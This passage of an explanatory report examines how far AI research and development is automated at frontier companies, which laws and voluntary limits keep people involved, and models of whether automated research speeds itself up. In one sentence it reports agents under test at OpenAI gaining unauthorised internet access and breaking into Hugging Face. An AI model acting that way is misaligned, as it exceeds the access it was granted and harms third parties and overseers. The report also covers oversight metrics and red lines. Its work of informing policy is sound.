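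AI companies still have some of AT&T's problems. Google has let some teams at DeepMind, its AI laboratory, use Anthropic's Claude Code alongside Google's own models. In *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Jacobs reports friction among employees over which tools to use.

Narayanan's prediction also allows for fast adoption in these companies. He tells Cotra that AI will affect the rest of the world gradually "no matter what happens inside AI companies". She worries about this combination, in which companies use AI almost exclusively to build better AI and outsiders notice little until late. She asks what he would think if internal records showed AI getting authority across broad areas, leading teams and moving significant sums of money. Narayanan answers that this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views.

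### What the company figures count

Some such records are now public. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that went into production and that the company can trace to Claude. The tracing has gaps, and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools, so people wrote less than 20 percent. Anthropic's leaders have also cited 90 percent or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code.

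The figure doesn't show who decided what to build, who checked it, or whether people write less code than before. If the typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80 percent of it, the other 20 percent is 1.6 times the engineer's entire output in 2024. If Claude wrote 90 percent, the rest would be 0.8 times the 2024 output. One guess, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers become less than twice as productive when AI writes 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value.

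Some of the extra code is for work that nobody did before. In the earlier Anthropic survey, 27 percent of the work people did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Such work raises AI's share without taking any work away from researchers.

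A second measure covers research as well as code. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that applies Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale to the company's own work. By August, Claude had reached level 4, at which a person only supervises, for 26 percent of AI research and development. Chan and colleagues give the starting point as 1 percent in March, while Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts it below 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at level 3, under close human direction. None was at level 5.

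Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's acknowledgement that there is no standard method and that AI may be judging work that AI did. The index also can't show how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from staff becoming more willing to use it. Claude may have become capable of leading this work only during those months, in which case the company adopted it almost at once, or it may have been capable a year earlier, in which case part of the rise is staff catching up with what it could already do. Either way, Claude came to lead a quarter of the work in about half a year, whereas AT&T needed two decades to mechanise half of its network.

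Google reports that AI generates most of its new code and that most code changes still need a person. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the AI-generated share at 25 percent in 2024, 50 percent in autumn 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The first figure measures how much of the code AI wrote, and the second measures how many changes a person had any part in. If an engineer tells an agent what to change, corrects it once and lets it write every line, that change raises both figures.

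By the second measure, about 12 percent of changes at Google DeepMind needed no human steering. This figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 26 percent, because Anthropic counts work that a person requested and supervised, and Google might well count that involvement as steering. Google's figure also covers only code, while Anthropic's covers research and development as a whole.

These figures fit the view that AI companies adopt AI quickly. They don't measure the adoption gap, because none of them measures how much of the remaining human work AI could have done at the same cost.

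### Handing over the work too early

A company may also give AI work that people still do better. According to Jacobs, internal documents at Meta set a target for 65 percent of engineers in some teams to use AI to write more than 75 percent of their code in the first half of 2026. Google has in some cases tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews. Engineers under such a target have a reason to use AI even for tasks it does worse than they do. Semafor reports that the social media company Snap cut its planned headcount as soon as AI was generating 65 percent of its new code, a figure that doesn't measure the code's quality.

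Anthropic may have handed coding to Claude before Claude could do it as well as people. Many of its staff believed that Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and matched it only around the middle of 2026, yet Claude's share of the code grew throughout. This need not have been a mistake. If a person's improvement gains 1 percent for $20,000 and an agent's gains half a percent for $5,000, a laboratory that can combine small gains should buy the agent's. It should do so even though the work is not automatable under the definition, since the agent's results are not equivalent to the person's.

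Early automation does more damage when the faults are hard to see. A laboratory that mistook the lucky training runs in Epoch AI's test for real improvements would carry those false improvements into larger and more expensive experiments. It would automate a larger share of its research but make slower progress.

### Tracking automation from the inside

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics that companies could collect. Two measure what AI can do, one tracks gains in compute efficiency, and four concern human oversight, including how often AI subverts the research process. The other seven relate to how much work AI actually does.

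| Metric | What would suggest more automation | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Researchers report larger time savings | People misjudge their own productivity |
| Role of AI in major decisions | AI's recommendations settle training launches or the division of compute | Researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputation |
| Researchers' time | Hours move from coding and experiments to directing and reviewing AI | Company priorities change, and time does not measure mental effort |
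| Headcount and performance | Fewer researchers, or a wider gap between the best and the rest | Funding and the job market also affect hiring |
| Use of compute | Internal inference grows relative to inference for customers | Efficiency gains and customer demand shift the balance |
| Capital share | Compute takes a larger part of research spending | Training runs grow, chip prices rise, or the company wastes compute |
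| Permission lists | AI may take significant actions without approval | Exceptions are easy to get, or approval is a formality |

Growth in staff at the frontier laboratories is weak evidence against automation. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each researcher more productive. A company may keep hiring while AI takes over most tasks, as long as some activity, such as setting the direction of research, still depends on people.

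The capital share can mislead in the other direction. A laboratory that spends $400 million on salaries and $600 million on compute has a capital share of 60 percent. If the price of its chips doubles and it buys the same number, the share rises to 75 percent, although nobody's work has changed. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the share together with a breakdown of compute, which would show whether the extra money went to running AI systems as researchers or to training.

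A company could detect work handed over too early by tracking another of the fourteen metrics, the proportion of AI's code and analyses found to have defects, broken down by how closely people reviewed them. If this proportion rises along with AI's share of the work, the company is probably giving its models work they can't yet do well. This works better for code than for research, where reviewers may disagree about what counts as a defect and may take years to find one.

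Most of these metrics measure automation after it has happened, and they may change little in response to the automation that matters most. If AI does nearly everything except set the direction of research, automating that too could sharply accelerate progress while barely affecting the metrics.

Outsiders also have to trust the companies that collect the data, and Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early attempt at outside checking. METR saw internal evidence and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying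 it could help other developers move faster.

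## Laws, company rules and public opposition that keep people in research

A laboratory that wants to hand its research to AI may not be free to do so. Cunningham and colleagues write that politics and regulation could slow deployment substantially even if the technical conditions for self-sustaining acceleration are met. But few of the rules now in force or under discussion would keep anyone in a research job. Most would slow progress or let outsiders monitor it.

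### What the rules act on

A ban on AI improving AI blocks automation while it is in force. A rule requiring human approval is weaker, and its effect depends on what needs approval. If a person must approve every experiment and spends ten minutes on each, a laboratory that runs 1,000 experiments a day needs 21 people working full time on approvals. If one approval covers a new model's first three months of work, AI can do all the research during that time.

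A requirement that a named person be responsible for certain decisions prevents full automation, because a person still does part of the work. AI can do everything else, so how much the requirement slows research depends on how much work it reserves for people. Tarn's board wanted a responsible person for every change, which kept many people busy. If the same rule applied only to launching frontier training runs, it would occupy a handful of people.

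Under a waiting period, a laboratory must wait for some time after training a new model before using it for research, and it keeps using the previous model until then. If a laboratory finishes a better model every 60 days, a 14-day wait means that its research relies on the previous model about a quarter of the time, and a 60-day wait means that its research is always one model behind. The only additional tasks this leaves to people are those that the new model can do and the old one can't. A waiting period therefore delays some automation but doesn't prevent it, and it also slows progress.

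Limits on compute mostly slow progress, whoever is doing the research. A cap on compute for experiments slows both people and AI, but a cap on the inference that runs AI researchers restricts only AI labour. A cap on a laboratory's total compute could also favour people, by making chips so scarce that the laboratory would rather use them for something other than running AI researchers.

### The law at the end of 2026

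The laws in force require companies to report. Chan and colleagues cite California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of 2025, along with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They concluded in September 2026 that the existing mandatory frameworks either cover AI research inside companies inadequately or don't specify which indicators a company must report. None of the three requires a company to employ human researchers or to consult one before a model starts an experiment, so a company could meet its reporting duties and still automate all its research.

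The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would apply the Californian and New York approach nationally, including required reports on the risks of using models internally. According to the newsletter article *AI #179 Part 2*, it would also create an emergency shutdown power and permanently prevent states from enforcing their own rules. A shutdown could halt automated research, but the reporting requirements would not reserve any research for people.

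In September 2026 President Trump and technology executives signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Companies that honour the accord will need people to inspect the work, though not necessarily to do it. The accord doesn't set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outside evaluators such as METR still get access at the companies' discretion.

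### Proposals for stronger limits

Chinese and Western scientists made a much stricter demand in Beijing, at one of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) cites this as an example of a red line, a limit that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if it is crossed.

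How much this rule would block depends on how "itself" and "approval" are interpreted. If a model's successor counts as the model itself, the rule covers most of what Claude now does at Anthropic. If it doesn't, a company could automate the development of every later model without breaking the rule. And if a research director can approve a year of work in advance, people would have little to do even under the broader reading of "itself".

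Chan and colleagues give a longer list of options for governments to consider. Independent evaluators could examine AI systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Governments could make further development conditional on safety measures or wider consultation, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They could also prepare with data-centre operators to pause particular AI research workloads. Such a pause would restrict automation directly, whereas a limit on capabilities would apply to a laboratory even if people did all its research. Chan and colleagues warn that badly drafted powers could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

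RAND, an American policy research organisation, published *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* in October. In it, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) look for policies that would work across a range of plausible trajectories. They found no systematic reporting by the laboratories on how much research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements began as an AI's idea. A legal limit on the automated share of research would be hard to enforce without such figures. They also found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda, so a law reserving that task for people would barely affect companies today but could hold them back considerably once AI set better agendas than people.

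The RAND analysis also gives a security reason for keeping people involved. AI research agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's code, data and models. Anyone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the systems it helps to build.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The ban would cover the technology itself, so human researchers could not build it either.

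### What researchers thought of red lines

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of them current or former employees of frontier companies. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the group was split on whether red lines were a good idea.

Even supporters of red lines saw problems with them. One forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line became, the less it had to do with the danger it was meant to prevent. A limit on a benchmark score, for instance, is easy to check, but a model could exceed it harmlessly or stay below it and still transform research. Another interviewee, at a frontier company, called verification "a nightmare". A limit could also come too early and hold back useful work, or come too late to be useful. One former frontier-company researcher gave red lines qualified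 support, describing them as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

Almost all the interviewees favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company had automated its research. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. But reporting doesn't keep people in research. One professor expected that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means".

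The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews took place a year before Claude came to lead a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, and some interviewees may have changed their minds since.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Some companies have adopted limits without waiting for a law. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model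 over safety concerns*, the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which research is exempt.

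Neither measure returns research to people. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and older versions of Claude can keep working during the 14 days. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety-related teams and is moving more than 100 other employees. If the agents working on capabilities research stay there, these transfers raise AI's share of that research.

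In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so a training run that starts in January can use whatever the company has learned since November.

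Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency lengthen the period. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. Waiting periods have a larger effect in this model because they apply to each new AI model in turn.

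| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
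| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one, and that this limits the delays. All these figures come from the same group's modelling, so they don't independently confirm one another. Lifland calls his estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait highly uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement.

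Outsiders also can't easily check whether Anthropic keeps its promises. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the run begin. The same critic still believes something was postponed. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to list on the stock market, where a false statement carries legal risk.

### The lawsuit and the data centres

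In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders. If they won, the order would stop both people and AI from developing these models.

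Public anger at data centres could limit compute. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that in mid-August 2026 people were already very alarmed about data centres and politicians were talking about little else. That anger then merged with fear of AI after news spread that agents OpenAI was testing had gained unauthorised internet access and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues worry that a backlash could produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

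Such a ban would be a poor way to keep people in research. Companies would keep the chips they have, which may be enough to replace their human researchers many times over once AI reaches expert level. The ban could also restrict the ordinary use of AI, which Fist and colleagues want to protect. They would rather the government define when automated research becomes dangerous, and then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

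### Whether companies would hold back

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that companies won't keep to voluntary limits while they are competing. A company that holds back for a week may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer. In 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

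Amodei (2026) replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also spread good practice. He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators, and it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding how good its model Astra was at hacking. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies have signed a letter calling for the tools to slow automated AI development deliberately.

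These examples show that companies will accept delays of a few weeks. A rule that kept people in jobs AI could do better would be a greater burden every year as AI improved. Even the promise to admit evaluators has been partly abandoned, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, because companies don't want to expose their intellectual property. Amodei doesn't think self-regulation is enough and wants Congress to act. If a law bound every American company, none of them could get ahead of the others by not waiting. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already require its companies to slow down, with little further preparation.

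### Whether states would

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them, and he rejects a pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. If Gould and Bostock's estimate is right, a 60-day wait would use up about four months of that lead, and the United States could lose that much and stay ahead if China got no faster. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as the competition permitted.

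The AI Futures Project has published a plan for a joint pause of a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and self-interest. But China may be less eager to race than that comparison implies. Interviewees who knew Chinese AI research told Field and colleagues that people there widely doubted an intelligence explosion, and a professor from China said the country's AI companies were focused on applications and profit. These were the impressions of a few people in 2025, and China's government may see the matter differently from its companies.

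Any agreement would also need a way to catch cheating. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre they know about, but they would struggle to tell whether the person who approved an AI's research plan had understood it, or even read it. Rivals who distrust each other may therefore find it easier to agree on limits to compute than on a duty to keep people in charge of research.

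## When a fully automated research process speeds itself up

Suppose a laboratory faces no such limits and hands all its research to AI. It spends $10 million a year on research, and an improvement costs $20,000 whether a person or an agent produces it. The agents therefore make 500 improvements a year, the same number its people made. Although the research is now fully automated, progress is no faster on the day of the switch than the day before.

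A more efficient algorithm can add researchers only when AI does the research. If it halves the compute an agent needs, the same chips can run twice as many agents. Whether progress then keeps getting faster depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

### A one-off speed-up

Automation can also greatly increase a laboratory's research labour. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, point out that a company could automate its research by replacing each person with a slightly better AI system, or by replacing them all with a million much better ones. The first would hardly increase the amount of research labour, while the second would increase it enormously.

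For their own model, they assume that 30 equally capable AI systems replace each researcher and that each system thinks 30 times as fast as a person, so research labour rises 900-fold. They estimate that software progress, meaning all AI progress that doesn't come from more compute, would be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

The speed-up is far smaller than 900-fold because extra researchers duplicate one another's work and share a fixed amount of experimental compute. In one of Davidson and Houlden's calculations, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times as fast. Thinking 30 times as fast causes no extra duplication and makes progress 5.5 times as fast. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers, one of which had only five respondents, imply speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden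 settle on a lower median estimate because weaker AI will probably have found the easiest improvements before full automation arrives.

Such a speed-up need not lead to another. If the price of an agent's improvement falls from $20,000 to $5,000, the laboratory can buy four times as much research with the same budget, and progress speeds up. If the price then stays at $5,000, the laboratory gains no more research labour to make progress accelerate again. If the price fell gradually over two years, progress would accelerate for two years and then stop accelerating, so even a long acceleration may be temporary.

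### Research papers that pay for more researchers

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, explains continuing acceleration with a toy model. In the model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month on a fixed set of chips. After two papers, AI is twice as efficient to run, so the same chips can support two researchers.

If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

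Now suppose that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. The third needs four and a half, which four researchers write in just over a month. Improvements still get harder to find, but the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed. In the toy model, the doublings become so quick that infinitely many fit into eight months.

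The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. It increases if each doubling takes less than twice as many, and decreases if it takes more.

### The growth law

Economists express the same idea in a law that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in whole economies:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, R is research effort, and δ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g:

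g = δ R^λ A^(−β)

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as much research effort makes efficiency grow twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times as much effort, because many researchers try the same things.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and efficiency has quadrupled, the same research effort produces half the growth rate it did before. If β were zero, a constant research effort would keep efficiency growing at a constant rate.

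A laboratory with a fixed human staff therefore slows down. If β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the second takes eight and a half months and the third a year. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, take more than 37 years. To maintain its original pace, the laboratory has to keep adding research effort, as frontier companies have done.

Under full automation, AI labour takes the place of R. It equals the inference compute the laboratory uses to run its AI researchers, K, multiplied by their efficiency, A. Putting K × A in place of R gives:

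g = δ K^λ A^(λ−β)

If the laboratory holds K fixed, only A can change the growth rate. A rise in A speeds growth up through λ, because the same chips now supply more research labour, and slows it down through β, because the next improvement is harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. If r equals 1, growth is steady, and if r is below 1, it slows down.

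The ratio r, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles during a period of steady growth. At r = 1.2, doubling effort slightly more than doubles efficiency, which supplies enough labour to make the next doubling quicker.

This derivation leaves out experimental compute and the time that experiments and training runs take. It also assumes that a method that saves training compute saves as much compute when the finished model runs, which need not be true. Finally, it measures research effort with a single number, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli considers this implausible, since it means that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

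### Ten doublings at three values of r

Three laboratories have fully automated their research and hold their compute fixed. In each, β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. They differ only in λ, which is 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so their values of r are 1.2, 1 and 0.8. Under the growth law, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so doublings get about 7 percent shorter each time at r = 1.2 and about 7 percent longer at r = 0.8.

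| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 4.5 months | 6 months | 7.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 11.2 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 45 months | 60 months | 84 months |
| Twenty doublings in total | 67 months | 120 months | 251 months |

AI does all the research in all three laboratories, but only the one with r = 1.2 accelerates. The three would be hard to tell apart at first, because the second doubling takes 5.6 months in the fastest laboratory and 6.4 months in the slowest. Even the slowest completes ten doublings far sooner than the laboratory with a fixed human staff, which needs 37 years. Full automation can therefore make research much faster without causing self-sustaining acceleration.

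At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to only about 90 months. Under this law, self-sustaining acceleration always reaches infinity in a finite time, so it is always an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. Growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity only if λ or β changes along the way.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how sharply. Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated effort, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1, so the pace changes much faster in their examples. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year, which they think may be close to the current yearly gain from software and hardware combined. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

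Any remaining human researchers weaken the feedback, because their number doesn't grow with efficiency. If people and AI can replace each other on every task, research effort is the sum of their labour. By the growth law, growth then accelerates only if AI's share of that labour is greater than 1/r. At r = 1.2, that share is 83 percent. The laboratory in the earlier example, with 5,000 people and AI labour equivalent to another 20,000, has a share of 80 percent, so its growth would be slowing slightly. Growth would start to accelerate after efficiency had risen by another quarter.

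Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. Under full automation, this equals what Cunningham and colleagues call the total elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of progress, dA/dt, rises when efficiency rises by 1 percent. The two versions of r are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1. The laboratory with r = 1.2 in the table has r = 1.1 in Ord's sense, and the one with r = 0.8 has r = 0.9.

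### Inferring r from two growth rates

Nobody has observed a fully automated laboratory long enough to measure r directly, so economists infer it from the record of human research. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the increase in research effort must have exactly offset the increase in difficulty. In the growth law, λ times the growth rate of research effort then equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so λ/β is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

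Tadepalli, for example, estimates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff at frontier laboratories. He assumes that efficiency has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.92, and that staff has been growing about 2.4-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07.

Small changes in either number can move the result across the threshold. If staff had only doubled each year, r would be 1.33, and if they had tripled, it would be 0.84. Estimates of efficiency growth differ even more. Tadepalli pools four sources with rates from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, which would give r values from 0.1 to 1.36. The lowest rate covers only gains that don't depend on the scale of training, and the highest comes from the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test.

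The division also assumes steady growth, and it can be badly wrong when growth is uneven. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers publish unusually detailed records. Between 2013 and 2024, its efficiency grew by 55 percent a year, while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23 percent a year. Dividing the two gives an r of 2.4, which suggests strong acceleration. Erdil and colleagues used a more careful method, fitting the growth law to 255 measurements of the program's strength and allowing for random jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. They got an r of 0.83, which suggests a slowdown.

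Even in the more careful estimate, Erdil and colleagues couldn't correct for the possibility that the developers ran more tests when progress looked promising. In that case, the tests were partly a result of progress as well as a cause.

### The published estimates

Erdil and colleagues had much less data for four other fields, little more than the average rate at which efficiency improved in each over several years. They combined this rate with the growing number of authors publishing on the subject and with broad prior assumptions about λ and β. Tadepalli lists two further estimates by Ho and Whitfill.

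| Source | Field or basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
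| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted for full automation | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, with growing compute | none given | 1–4 |
| Eth and Davidson | The same, with compute held fixed | none given | 0.5–2 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of fixed tasks and laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

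Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. The estimate for language models is the most relevant to frontier AI, and its whole range is above 1. But it comes from a period when compute was growing quickly, so it doesn't show what would happen if a laboratory held its compute fixed.

The ranges are wide partly because nobody knows which researchers to count. For a chess program, one could count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and this makes r look smaller. A narrow count can also miss ideas from neighbouring fields.

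The gains are just as hard to measure. Eth and Davidson cite one analysis of image recognition in which efficiency doubled every 9 months and another in which it doubled every 16 months. For a given growth in research effort, the faster rate makes r almost twice as large. Their highest estimate of r, 4, comes from a rough comparison for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by 28 percent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. They advise treating this result with particular caution.

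Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* identifies two errors in some earlier analyses. They used estimates of software progress that were too low, and correcting those estimates makes an explosion seem more likely. They also ignored the fact that some innovations help mainly at larger scales of training. Accounting for this makes an explosion seem less likely if compute stops growing.

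### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden tried to adapt an estimate from the past to a fully automated laboratory. They started with computer vision data, which they considered the best available, and made five adjustments.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
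| Multiply by 1.45 | Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding add further gains | 4 |
| Cut by a quarter | Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers can't pick easy gains at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The final value of r is close to the first only because large adjustments nearly cancel out. The doubling for more capable models is a compromise between machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The final r would be about 1.0 with a factor of 1.7 and about 1.5 with a factor of 2.5.

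The cut for experimental compute matters even more. Elsewhere in their model, Davidson and Houlden give research labour and experimental compute equal weight. If both had grown at the same rate in the past, half of the measured progress would have been due to compute, and r should fall by half when compute stops growing, which would lower the final value to about 0.8. They choose a smaller cut because they think the most important experiments are nearly as large as frontier training runs, and growing compute hasn't allowed laboratories to run more of those. This argument is reasonable, but whether their median is above or below 1 depends on it.

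They made a separate estimate that counts only improvements in the cost of running AI, so it doesn't convert better capabilities into an equivalent number of extra researchers. This estimate gives an r between about 1 and 2. That is some evidence that the conversion isn't producing the whole result, although the estimate starts from the same computer vision data.

### What the estimates support

Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion driven by software alone is "at least decently likely" if AI automates research, hardware stays constant and people don't intervene, but that nobody can be confident either way. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) puts the chance that the software feedback loop alone makes progress accelerate at about 50 percent. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that it does, at least at first. In 56 percent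 of Tadepalli's simulations, r is above 1, but acceleration in his model also requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough.

These figures agree closely, but they are not independent. Davidson is an author of two of the Forethought studies, and all four sources rely on the same computer vision research and the same growth law. The 60 percent also mostly reflects how little anyone knows about r, because it follows almost entirely from the range that Davidson and Houlden assume. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with equal weight on equal percentage changes, which places 58 percent of the probability above 1.

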